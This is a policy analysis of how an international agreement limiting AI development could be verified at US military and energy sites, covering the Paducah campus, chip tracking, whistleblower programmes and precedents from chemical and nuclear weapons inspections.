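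**Environmental reviews** usually describe a project's buildings, power supply and water use, but federal law lets agencies keep classified information out of the published version. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy did not have to publish an environmental statement on a weapons store in Hawaii, because doing so could reveal whether the store held nuclear weapons. The government could use the same argument for a classified data hall. For an unclassified campus, the greater risk is that the project will be exempted from review, as the July 2025 order encourages.

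**Air permits** are often the most useful documents. Diesel generators and gas turbines normally need them, and an application may give the number and capacity of the machines, the number of buildings planned, the address and the owner. The Clean Air Act generally requires federal facilities to follow state rules, and it does not let companies withhold emissions data as a trade secret. The President can exempt the government's own sources of pollution for a year at a time if this is in the country's "paramount interest", but a private tenant's turbines should still need a permit.

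Utility-commission filings can show a campus's expected load, unless the utility is granted confidential treatment. Federal regulators can also withhold details of critical electrical infrastructure on security grounds. A campus that generated all its own power might never appear in these filings.

**Solicitations** give acreage, minimum loads and deadlines. But an agency can restrict sensitive attachments to approved bidders, and it need not advertise a purchase if the notice itself would compromise national security. A verifier is therefore unlikely to find a public call for bids to supply chips for a classified hall.

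Even routine lists can omit exact locations for security reasons. The federal energy-efficiency programme ENERGY STAR publishes the names, owners and floor areas of 314 certified data centres but gives only the state each one is in, "to respect security concerns". However, at least one of the names is a street address.

### What an outsider could know about Paducah

Paducah is a good test because the developers have announced a great deal but, as far as the public record shows, have not built anything yet.

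#### Location

The Department of Energy says the campus would occupy about 785 acres of leased land, a little over a fifth of the whole site. The signed lease should give the exact boundary. Until the boundary is known, an analyst has to watch the entire site and could easily mistake other construction for the data centre.

Other construction nearby could be mistaken for the data centre. In February 2026, the Department of Energy reported that crews were clearing trees for a uranium enrichment plant on 100 acres leased to General Matter, a nuclear fuel company. A laser enrichment plant planned in the same county would stand on a 665-acre plot next to the federal site, according to New Kentucky Home (2026), the state's economic development website. Both plants will probably need large buildings, substations and some cooling. An analyst who saw the cleared land in February and assumed it was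 for the data centre would have been wrong, because it was for General Matter's plant and the department did not announce the data centre campus until July.

#### Power and computing

At a peak PUE of 1.4, the figure Epoch AI usually uses for a company like Brookfield, the developers' 1.2 GW of computer power would require 1.68 GW of facility power. The 1.8 GW of utility capacity they announced may therefore include only a small reserve.

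With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the campus would provide about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly 50% more than if it ran H100s. The developers will probably be able to buy even more efficient chips by the time the first halls open, so the final figure could be higher.

The announced cost is a poor guide to size. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion, chips included, for each gigawatt of electricity its computers can draw. On that basis, the $100 billion project would have 2.6 GW for its computers, more than twice what the developers say. The cost of the gas plant and batteries may explain much of the difference.

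#### What to look for as it is built

An analyst can estimate in advance how much cooling equipment the finished campus should have. Cooling 1.2 GW of computers would take at least 40 towers like those at Google's Omaha building, which remove about 30 MW each, or more than 1,200 air-cooled chillers of about 1 MW each. A much smaller number would mean that the campus was unfinished, that it used a different cooling system or that the developers had scaled it back. The 2 GW gas plant may have its own cooling equipment, which the analyst would have to exclude. The plant's air permit should help by giving the number of turbines and perhaps a site plan.

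#### Timing

Once construction begins, satellite images should give better estimates of completion dates than the announced 2031 or 2032. At a Chinese data centre, for example, Epoch AI noticed that one building had all its chillers and needed only its roof. It inferred from how long earlier buildings had taken that this one would open by the end of 2026 (Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*). The opening of the first hall at Paducah will be the hardest to predict because there will be no earlier halls to compare it with.

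#### Users

The Paducah campus has no announced customer. Brookfield would operate it, but another company could own the chips and a third could rent them. Epoch AI often cannot establish who uses a data centre, even with good images and permits, because the contracts are secret. A tenant might announce itself, as OpenAI did at Portsmouth. Otherwise, an outsider could not tell whose models were running at Paducah, even after counting every chiller.

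## Counting chips and hearing from staff when the site is closed

A verifier who cannot find a small data hall from outside, or tell who uses a large one, can try counting chips instead. If the verifier knew how many AI chips the world's factories had made, and could count nearly all of them at declared sites, a closed site would matter only when chips were missing. The count would not show where the missing chips had gone, so the verifier would probably have to hear from someone who had sold, installed or used them to connect them to a particular building.

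### The case for tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips mainly because a state could split a forbidden training run among data centres small enough to hide, such as 20 clusters of 5,000 H100s. They think a state determined to cheat could easily afford this, even if splitting the work made it 30% more expensive. Power would not be much of an obstacle either, since the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each of which could supply at least one such cluster.

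They also argue that a search for data centres would catch too much computing unrelated to AI. When they wrote, more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. Some non-AI data centres run classified government networks, which no state would want to open to inspection. A verifier who tracked chips could leave such a building alone as long as no AI chips went in.

Few factories can make the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a verifier would have to monitor fewer than 20, and some production steps are even more concentrated. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at the packaging plants could therefore count most new chips before they reached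 any customer. This would be especially useful to a foreign government checking American bases, because its count would not depend on American records.

### What manufacturers and governments would have to do

Each state would first declare the AI chips it already had, and inspectors would count them. Manufacturers would then record every new chip through fabrication, testing and packaging until its installation at a declared site, as Koopmanschap and Barten propose in *How to Catch a GPU*. After that, cameras or repeated inspections would have to confirm that the chips stayed there. At any later date, the verifier could calculate:

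missing chips = chips at the start + chips made since − chips destroyed − chips in transit or storage − chips counted at declared sites

An owner could hide a violation in any of these terms. An owner who claims to have scrapped 10,000 old chips might have moved them to a bunker, so inspectors would need to watch the destruction. Newer chips could report their location by answering timed signals from servers around the world, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answers.

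For a declared hall that inspectors may not enter, delivery records would at least give an upper limit on the number of chips inside.

Scher and Thiergart want governments to start locating chips well before any agreement, since older chips have no secure way to report where they are. Governments could track resales, require large computing companies to report the locations of their data centres, and offer tax incentives to small owners who move their chips into large facilities. They also suggest tighter export controls, but warn that these might speed up China's own chip production. The Army's offers of land conflict with their advice to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities, where verification could be much harder.

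*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. Chips last only a few years, but a country that built its own factories and then left the agreement could go on making them. If monitoring production proved infeasible, the agreement would instead ban making new AI chips. The ban would still require some inspection to confirm that the factories had closed or were making only other chips.

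### How far the public count gets

No such register exists, but public estimates give some idea of what a register could achieve. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

The figures are labelled "chips" but appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The table breaks down the total at the end of 2025. Its first three rows combine separate Epoch AI estimates and add up to 15.7 million.

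| Owner | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese customers, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| Everyone else, known and unknown | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place would draw about 1.56 GW, more than the campus planned for Savannah River, and satellites would probably find them. A state trying to hide them would do better to spread them over a hundred halls of 10,000 each.

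The figure of one million is a judgement rather than a calculation, and the errors in the count are at least as large. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPU chips alone ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread of 1.4 million, which is larger than the supposed gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses most confidence in the Nvidia estimates and least in those for Amazon's Trainium chips.

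When it comes to military bases, a more serious problem is that Epoch AI traced the 15.7 million to owners, not to buildings. A company could openly own chips and install some of them in an undeclared hall, and they would still count as traced. The million is a limit only on hidden ownership, so a hidden cluster belonging to a well-known company could be larger.

The total is also nearly a year old, and production has grown quickly since. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Broadcom's TPU shipments had doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 800,000 physical chips. At that ratio, 400,000 chips would provide a million H100-equivalents, so inspectors would have to record each chip's model as well as the number of chips.

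### What the count leaves out at bases and laboratories

#### Chips that a company owns and the military uses

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented computing to the company that owns the chips. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At Fort Bliss and Dugway, the Army wants its rent paid in computing. A private company would probably own the chips there, so the count could include every chip without showing that the Army was using thousands of them.

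A register would have to list users as well as owners to avoid this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) begins to list users, but it covers five leading AI developers and no armed forces.

#### Secret purchases

Smuggling into China gives the best evidence of how many chips can be diverted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Epoch AI thinks most of these chips passed through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies, so they are probably part of the 3.36 million in the table's "everyone else" row. The median estimate would be about a fifth of that row.

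Investigators found some of this trade through comparisons that a register would make routine. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. Customs records can also disagree. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

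An American agency could buy chips for a classified hall through a contractor, without using smugglers, and the purchase would be indistinguishable from those of smaller customers in the public figures. A foreign verifier would notice only if the manufacturer had to report the chips' final destination and the verifier could check it.

#### Older chips

Epoch AI's ownership data begin in 2022, and it acknowledges that coverage is weaker before 2023. Older chips do much less computing, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, a laboratory might keep old machines for many years, and sales records would be a poor way to find them. The verifier would have to rely on the laboratory's declaration or an inspection.

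#### Chips made in China

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing, at least by the chips' rated speed. Epoch AI assigns all Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group, because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad. Outsiders can't tell from that estimate whether the nuclear weapons laboratory at Mianyang owns many of the chips or none.

Inspectors in Taiwan would not see chips made in China, so they would need access to Chinese factories as well. Koopmanschap and Barten say their analysis does not cover how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement at home. Until someone solves that problem, chip tracking will probably give a better count of American than of Chinese computing.

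### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can fill some of these gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, proposes three ways to learn from them: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. All three rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models.

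A hidden cluster would involve many people besides AI researchers. Builders, electricians and guards would know about the building, suppliers would know about the chips and power equipment, and finance and legal staff would know about the payments. Some of these people would work outside the fence and might not need a security clearance, which makes them promising sources of information about a closed site.

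Whistleblowers need a safe way to talk to the verifier. Encrypted messages do little to protect someone whose computer and office are under surveillance. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier controls. If every visit lasted the same time, the employer could not tell who had reported something. The verifier would check the list of employees against publications and social media, in case the host state had left out the people who knew most.

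During a visit, employees could also read the declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. An employee who had never heard of a violation might still notice that a project had far fewer chips than declared.

Interviews can expose a violation even when nobody wants to disclose it, because colluding staff have to keep their stories consistent and some will do it badly. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages, break into computers or recruit a source without the host state's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But an agency may refuse to reveal how it knows something, and other governments then have to decide whether to believe it.

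#### Why cleared staff are harder to hear from

A host state can limit knowledge of a classified hall to a few people. Baker and colleagues consider all methods that rely on people seriously weak against a group that is small, well vetted and closely watched. Automation could make such groups even smaller.

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the group matters. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report is:

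1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose each staff member's chance of reporting, *p*, is 1%. With 300 staff, the chance of at least one report is 95%, but with 30 it is only 26%. Vetting should also reduce *p*. If *p* fell to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report from 30 staff would be about 3%.

Secrecy law is one reason to expect *p* to be low. In the United States, as in most countries, giving secrets to a foreign government is a serious crime, and most of an international inspectorate's staff would be foreigners. Cleared Americans can complain to inspectors general or to the intelligence committees of Congress, but these are part of their own government. If that government had ordered the violation, a complaint might never reach the verifier.

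Many cleared employees would also know too little to report anything. A technician might maintain the cooling without learning what the computers did or whether the government had declared them.

#### Protection for narrow disclosures

Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree in advance on what a whistleblower may disclose. An employee could describe a possible violation in general terms and give the verifier enough information to investigate. Employees would still be forbidden to hand over models, data or code. The parties would also agree on which questions the verifier could ask, and employees could tell their employer if the verifier pressed them for more.

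An employee at a classified hall might be permitted to say whether a building contains AI chips that the host state has not declared. The employee could answer yes or no without describing the work. The host state would have to write this exception into its secrecy law, because a promise in a treaty might not protect the employee from prosecution at home.

Money and asylum could encourage people to come forward. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Rewards also attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the allegation. Such evidence may be hard to get from a hall that outsiders can't enter.

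### Illustration: a suspected classified hall

Suppose a verifier starts out thinking there is a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that a military base has an undeclared hall with 10,000 H100s, and then receives three pieces of evidence. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the hall exists | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chillers beside an old building | 80% | 20% | 4 |
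| A supplier cannot account for 10,000 chips | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| An employee reports an undeclared AI hall | 30% | 3% | 10 |

The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. By Bayes' rule, the verifier multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for each piece of evidence:

1/19 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 200/19, or about 10.5 to 1

This is a probability of 91%. The starting point matters too: with an initial probability of 1%, the same evidence would give only 67%.

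Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the three pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hall exists. They may not be if, for example, the employee has never been inside the building but saw the new chillers and guessed what they were for. The employee's report would then add nothing to the satellite image, and its ratio would be 1 instead of 10.

The missing chips may not be independent evidence either. An analyst who has seen the chillers might keep searching suppliers' records until one shows a gap. If gaps are common, the analyst would find one whether or not the hall existed.

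| How the evidence is related | Combined ratio | Probability of a hall |
|---|---|---|
| All three pieces are independent | 200 | 91% |
| The employee relied partly on the chillers (ratio of 2) | 40 | 68% |
| The employee relied only on the chillers | 20 | 51% |
| The chillers also prompted a search that was bound to find missing chips | 4 | 17% |

The verifier has the same three pieces of evidence in every row, yet the probability ranges from 17% to 91%. So before multiplying anything, the verifier should ask how the employee knew about the hall and why the analyst checked that particular supplier.

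Baker and colleagues describe their verification methods as "largely independent". This seems reasonable for a commercial data centre with hundreds of staff. At a classified hall, one small group could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and its members might also falsify the chip records. The verifier would therefore learn much less from three clean results than if the sources were independent.

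At a closed site, silence from the staff is also weaker evidence that there is no data hall. Suppose the verifier has two independent pieces of evidence for a hall, the chillers and the missing chips, but no report from staff. If the chance of a report from a real hall was only 30%, the silence lowers the probability that the hall exists from 51% to 43%. If the site had 300 ordinary employees and the chance of a report was 95%, the same silence would lower that probability to about 5%.

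## Getting inspectors into secret sites: the nuclear and chemical record

A verifier can learn only a limited amount about a closed site from its chillers, chip records and staff. If it still suspects a hidden data hall, it has to request entry. Governments have already negotiated rules for such requests at nuclear and chemical weapons sites. The usual compromise is managed access, which lets the host state hide anything unrelated to what the inspectors are trying to establish.

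### Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), mostly make routine visits to declared plants. But a member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which can take place at any facility, declared or undeclared, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, considers challenge inspections the most significant part of the convention.

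#### From notice to entry

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets a deadline for each step of a challenge inspection. The table gives the deadlines for an undeclared site, counted from the inspection team's arrival at the point of entry, which would usually be an airport.

| Time | What must happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host state learns which site the team will inspect |
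| 12 hours after arrival | The host state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The team reaches the perimeter |
| 108 hours | The host state gives access inside the perimeter |
| Up to 84 hours more | The team inspects, and can stay longer only if the host state agrees |

With the minimum notice, the host state can have five days between learning of the inspection and letting the inspectors in. It has much less time at most declared facilities, because the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arrival and the briefing before entry can last three hours at most.

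The extra days at an undeclared site give the two sides time to negotiate the perimeter. The host state can propose a larger one, but it must include the whole area the inspectors requested. If they still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host state's proposed perimeter applies.

While they wait, the inspectors can film the exits, check departing lorries, and take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site.

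#### What the host state may hide

Once inspectors are inside, the host state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off data displays. It can limit chemical analysis to whether particular banned or controlled chemicals, or their breakdown products, are present, so that the inspectors do not learn what else the plant makes. In exceptional cases, the host state can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

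The host state can also ask inspectors to pick a limited number of buildings instead of seeing them all. This protects secrets well, but it can leave a large chance of missing a violation. If one of a site's 20 buildings hides a violation, inspectors who pick five at random have a 25% chance of picking it.

In return, the host state must allow "the greatest degree of access" consistent with its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may protect national security, but it may not use that right to conceal a violation. If it denies full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the thing is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

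The inspectors can't force their way in, but their report must assess how far the host state cooperated, so other governments will learn of any obstruction. Neither the accusing government's nationals nor the host state's may join the team. The accusing government can only send an observer, who sees as much of the site as the host state permits.

#### Why nobody has used it

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW and its members have practised them many times. Diplomats and researchers have offered several reasons. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser has to explain its suspicion, which may reveal how its intelligence agencies work. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and a guilty state can claim to be innocent. The accused state might also retaliate with a request of its own.

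States have often had less confrontational options too. They can ask each other for clarification, or they can invite OPCW experts to help, as Britain did after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. In Syria, the OPCW investigated alleged chemical attacks through a special fact-finding mission.

The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure that effect from the record. There is also no evidence of how well the timetable would work against a government that was really hiding something.

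### The Additional Protocol and the American exclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which are checks that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme, so checking declared material was not enough. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which states declare more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit more places.

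The inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. They are not allowed to check every declaration systematically. The host state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or avoid spreading information that would help someone build a weapon.

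As a state with nuclear weapons, the United States did not have to accept any of this. It signed its own version of the protocol in 1998, and that version took effect in January 2009. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), an article-by-article explanation for the Senate, describes what the government added.

The main addition is the national security exclusion, which lets the United States withhold any place, activity or information that it considers to have "direct national security significance". The United States has sole discretion over what qualifies. The affected department makes the decision, so the Department of Energy would decide for its laboratories and the Pentagon for its bases. The United States also declares only unclassified activities, and only where it expects to be able to give inspectors enough access to check the declaration. The U.S. State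 Department says the IAEA "knows and accepts" that the country will have undeclared nuclear material and activities.

The United States' exclusion under the protocol is a much stronger right of refusal than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, a state that closes a room during a challenge inspection must still try to answer the inspectors' question. When the United States uses its exclusion, the protocol no longer applies to whatever it has excluded, and it does not have to offer a substitute.

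The United States can also choose managed access instead of excluding inspectors. The State Department gives the example of an installation that does both unclassified civil nuclear work and national security work, where inspectors could visit the civil part if the government was confident it could protect the rest. The permitted measures are almost the same as in the chemical treaty: removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, limiting instruments and samples to the purpose of the visit, and sometimes admitting only individual inspectors.

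Environmental sampling has tighter limits. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth or collect soil, and a laboratory checks the samples for tiny particles of nuclear material. The government said it would use the exclusion to stop the IAEA from taking such samples at particular locations in current or former weapons-production sites, where the particles could reveal weapons secrets.

Congress added its own restrictions in 2006. Under the U.S. Code (2006), the government may not use the protocol to give the IAEA information of direct national security significance about sites associated with the Defense or Energy departments. The law also does not permit anyone to give the IAEA classified information. Under another section of the U.S. Code, the president must find, among other things, that sampling across a wide area would not expose sensitive locations or activities before it can take place.

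The United States was mainly trying to persuade other countries to accept inspections, not to prove its own compliance. An agreement that limited American AI development would have to verify US compliance, but an exclusion this broad would let the government keep the verifier out of every classified hall.

### Surplus uranium at Y-12

Despite these restrictions, IAEA inspectors worked for almost 15 years inside Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that makes uranium parts for American nuclear weapons. Y-12 is on the same federal reservation where the Department of Energy later offered land for AI data centres.

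In September 1993, President Clinton announced that the United States would let the IAEA inspect uranium and plutonium it no longer needed for weapons. He did not say which material or which sites. *Lessons Learned in Implementing IAEA Safeguards on U.S. Excess Fissile Materials* (Whitaker, 1997) describes what Y-12 then had to do.

The surplus highly enriched uranium, which is concentrated enough for use in weapons, was mixed in with uranium that the government was keeping. Nobody had planned or budgeted for separating them. Y-12 also had to find somewhere to store the surplus and isolate that store from the rest of the plant, although it was in the middle of the site.

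To check the containers' contents for themselves, the inspectors needed measuring stations and a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material. Y-12 installed these next to the store. The IAEA also applied its own containment and surveillance measures, typically seals and cameras, so that it would know if anyone disturbed the uranium between visits. Staff had to train as escorts, and Whitaker recommends that other sites rehearse with mock inspections.

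The preparations took less than a year. The government formally offered the store to the IAEA on 5 September 1994, the IAEA selected it three days later, and inspectors had verified its design and first inventory by 16 September. Whitaker quotes the IAEA as saying it had never verified so much material of such importance so quickly. He worked for the plant and may have chosen the most flattering assessment, but the dates support it.

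Inspections soon followed at the other surplus stores. Surplus plutonium was first inspected at the Hanford Site in Washington state in December 1994, according to a conference paper, *Implementation of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on United States excess*. In *Implementation of International Inspections in the United States*, Whitworth reports that a total of about 12 tonnes was under safeguards at Y-12, Hanford and Rocky Flats in Colorado. She also reports that the IAEA finished verifying the dilution of highly enriched uranium at the Portsmouth enrichment plant in Ohio in July 1998. OpenAI now plans to lease data centres around that plant.

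The inspections at Y-12 ended on 15 April 2009, according to White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*. The IAEA deselected the store that year, and in 2010 the store came off the list of American facilities the IAEA could choose to inspect.

Y-12 is good evidence that a weapons plant can let in foreign inspectors and still protect its secrets. But the inspectors checked only the uranium that the United States had offered and had no right to search the other buildings, so this is not evidence that they could have found something the plant was hiding.

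### Surplus plutonium at Savannah River

The Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where Amentum is negotiating a lease for a data centre, has the longer record. Its K Reactor made plutonium and tritium for weapons until 1988. The Department of Energy later turned the reactor building into a storage facility, mainly to take plutonium from Rocky Flats, which was closing.

*Cost Effective Measures for Meeting International Atomic Energy Agency Requirements in Storage* (Smith and Ferris, 2000) describes a plan for about 3,000 drums, each holding roughly 4.4 kg of plutonium. In 2002 the United States and the IAEA began negotiating to set aside part of the K-Area store for safeguards. *How To Maintain Effective IAEA Safeguards While Reducing Facility Impact* (Hasty, Butler and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 2.8 tonnes of plutonium was under safeguards by 2020. That would fill about 640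 drums at 4.4 kg each.

Inspectors at K-Area were checking less than 5% of the American surplus, which *Declarations, Verification, and Disposition Tracking* (Allender, Maxted and Gardner, 2024) puts at 61.9 tonnes or more.

#### What the inspectors could see

The inspectors could read the labels, weigh the drums and measure the neutrons and gamma rays coming through the sides. From these measurements they could estimate the amount and type of plutonium in each drum. The building was not equipped for opening the drums safely, so the inspectors could not send samples to a laboratory. The IAEA relied on seals and cameras to make up for this.

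The plan also kept weapon parts out of K-Area, which would store only "non-pit" plutonium. Pits are the finished plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, and their design is secret. The Department of Energy planned to keep the pits elsewhere, mostly at the Pantex Plant in Texas.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to inspect more sensitive material under the Trilateral Initiative. They developed instruments with an "information barrier". These measure a closed container but show the inspector only whether it passes a test, such as holding more than an agreed amount of plutonium. Puckett, Nicholas and colleagues describe a proposal to use K-Area for the initiative, with all measurements made on closed shipping containers. The three parties drafted a model agreement but never brought one into force.

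#### Why seals matter more than measurements

At the yearly inventory, the inspectors chose an average of 12 drums for gamma measurement and 14 for neutron measurement. Hasty and colleagues, who worked at the site's laboratory, proposed reducing this to eight drums in 2020 and four a year afterwards. They argued that by 2024 the IAEA would still be 99% confident of having found at least one bad drum if 3% of the drums were bad.

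The formula for the chance of at least one whistleblower report also gives, approximately, the chance of finding at least one bad drum in a random sample, with the share of bad drums in place of *p*. If 3% are bad, measuring 12 drums gives a 31% chance, and measuring four gives 11%. Reaching 99% takes about 150 drums. The proposed schedule adds up to only 24 from 2020 to 2024, which gives a 52% chance. The proposal must therefore rely partly on earlier measurements or other safeguards. An earlier measurement is useful only if nobody has opened the drum since, which the inspectors know from the seals and cameras.

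K-Area had more than 250 electronic seals that reported remotely, and staff replaced 73 in a year because of faults or weak batteries. Most replacements required moving stacks of drums, which exposed workers to radiation.

The K-Area store was quiet at first, but inspections became harder when the department started diluting plutonium there for disposal, because this work had to be restricted whenever inspectors were inside. Hasty and colleagues suggested sending the measurements securely to a room outside the protected area. Inspectors could then work without entering the store, but they would have to trust that the signal came from the right drum.

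#### Promises the host state could withdraw

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Commits to IAEA Monitoring for the Verifiable Disposition of Six*, the Energy Secretary said in 2016 that the United States would begin talks with the IAEA on monitoring the dilution of six more tonnes of plutonium. When the diluted plutonium began moving to an underground repository in New Mexico, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US begins shipping excess plutonium to WIPP for disposition* (2023) found no indication that the IAEA was taking part. Allender and colleagues report that the department was still negotiating the procedures in May 2024.

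A year later an executive order cancelled the "dilute and dispose" programme, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Savannah River Site completes "downblending" of Swiss plutonium* (2026). The site has continued to dilute some foreign plutonium. The United States had volunteered for inspection, so it could change its plans without breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Iraq's presidential sites, 1998

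Iraq had much less choice. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and created a commission called UNSCOM to check the chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA checked the nuclear programme.

UNSCOM wanted access to any place where Iraq might be hiding weapons or documents. In December 1997 Iraq told UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, that presidential sites were closed to inspectors. The United States and Britain threatened to bomb Iraq, and on 23 February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed a compromise in Baghdad.

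The compromise covered eight sites with a total area of about 31 square kilometres and more than 1,000 buildings. Inspectors could enter, but senior diplomats had to accompany them, and the group had to respect Iraq's security and dignity. The first visit took place on 26 March, a month after the agreement and more than three months after the refusal.

The inspectors found no banned weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led them, reported that Iraq had clearly emptied the sites. At the sites outside Baghdad, they found no documents or computers. Iraqi officials said they had cleared the buildings because they expected an attack, which was plausible given the threats.

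Iraq could present the visits as proof that it had nothing to hide, though its critics could reply that it had had months to move anything incriminating. The visits were also surveys announced in advance, so an empty building revealed little about what had been there before. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, which suggests that the sites may have held less than UNSCOM feared. But in 1998 the inspectors could not tell a site that Iraq had cleaned out from one that had never held anything banned.

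Iraq's fear of spying had some basis. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. Any state asked to open a secret site can cite this case.

### Parchin, 2005 and 2015

Parchin is a large military complex south-east of Tehran where Iran makes and tests explosives. The IAEA wanted to know whether Iran had used it for experiments related to nuclear weapons.

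#### The visits in 2005

The IAEA asked for access in 2004, and Iran admitted inspectors in January 2005. The inspectors had identified four areas of interest, but Iran let them choose only one and asked them to keep the number of buildings small. They chose five buildings and took environmental samples. In November, Iran let them visit another area. The samples from both visits showed no nuclear material, and the inspectors saw nothing suspicious in the buildings.

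These results were correct for the buildings the inspectors had visited but showed very little about the rest of Parchin. Member states later told the IAEA that Iran had installed a large steel chamber there in 2000 for explosives tests. The IAEA did not identify the building until March 2011, and its inspectors had not entered that building in 2005.

#### The visit in 2015

The IAEA asked to visit that building in early 2012, and Iran refused. From February 2012, satellite images showed Iran demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and altering the building. Iran let the agency in only after agreeing to a wider nuclear deal in July 2015. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, entered the building on 20 September 2015, more than three and a half years after the request, and found it empty and recently renovated.

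Iranian staff took the environmental samples while the IAEA monitored them. Critics argued that a suspect should not collect the evidence. Amano replied that the IAEA had followed its usual procedures and that the samples were authentic. The arrangement was defensible if the IAEA chose the sampling points and saw every step, but outsiders could not check whether it did, because the terms were confidential.

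The laboratory found two particles of natural uranium that appeared to be man-made. In its final assessment, in December 2015, the IAEA said that two particles were too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. It also said that the samples and satellite images did not support Iran's statement that the building had been used to store chemicals for explosives. Iran's work at the site, it said, had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. The IAEA's board closed the investigation that month.

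The delay gave Iran time for a clean-up that probably destroyed evidence, but the IAEA saw it in satellite images and reported it. Observers can treat the clean-up as a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove what Iran did in the building.

### A limit on how much a host state may close

Iraq and Iran both argued with inspectors about how much ground they could keep closed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 sets numerical limits on this in advance, but it has not entered into force, so no government has tested those limits in a real inspection.

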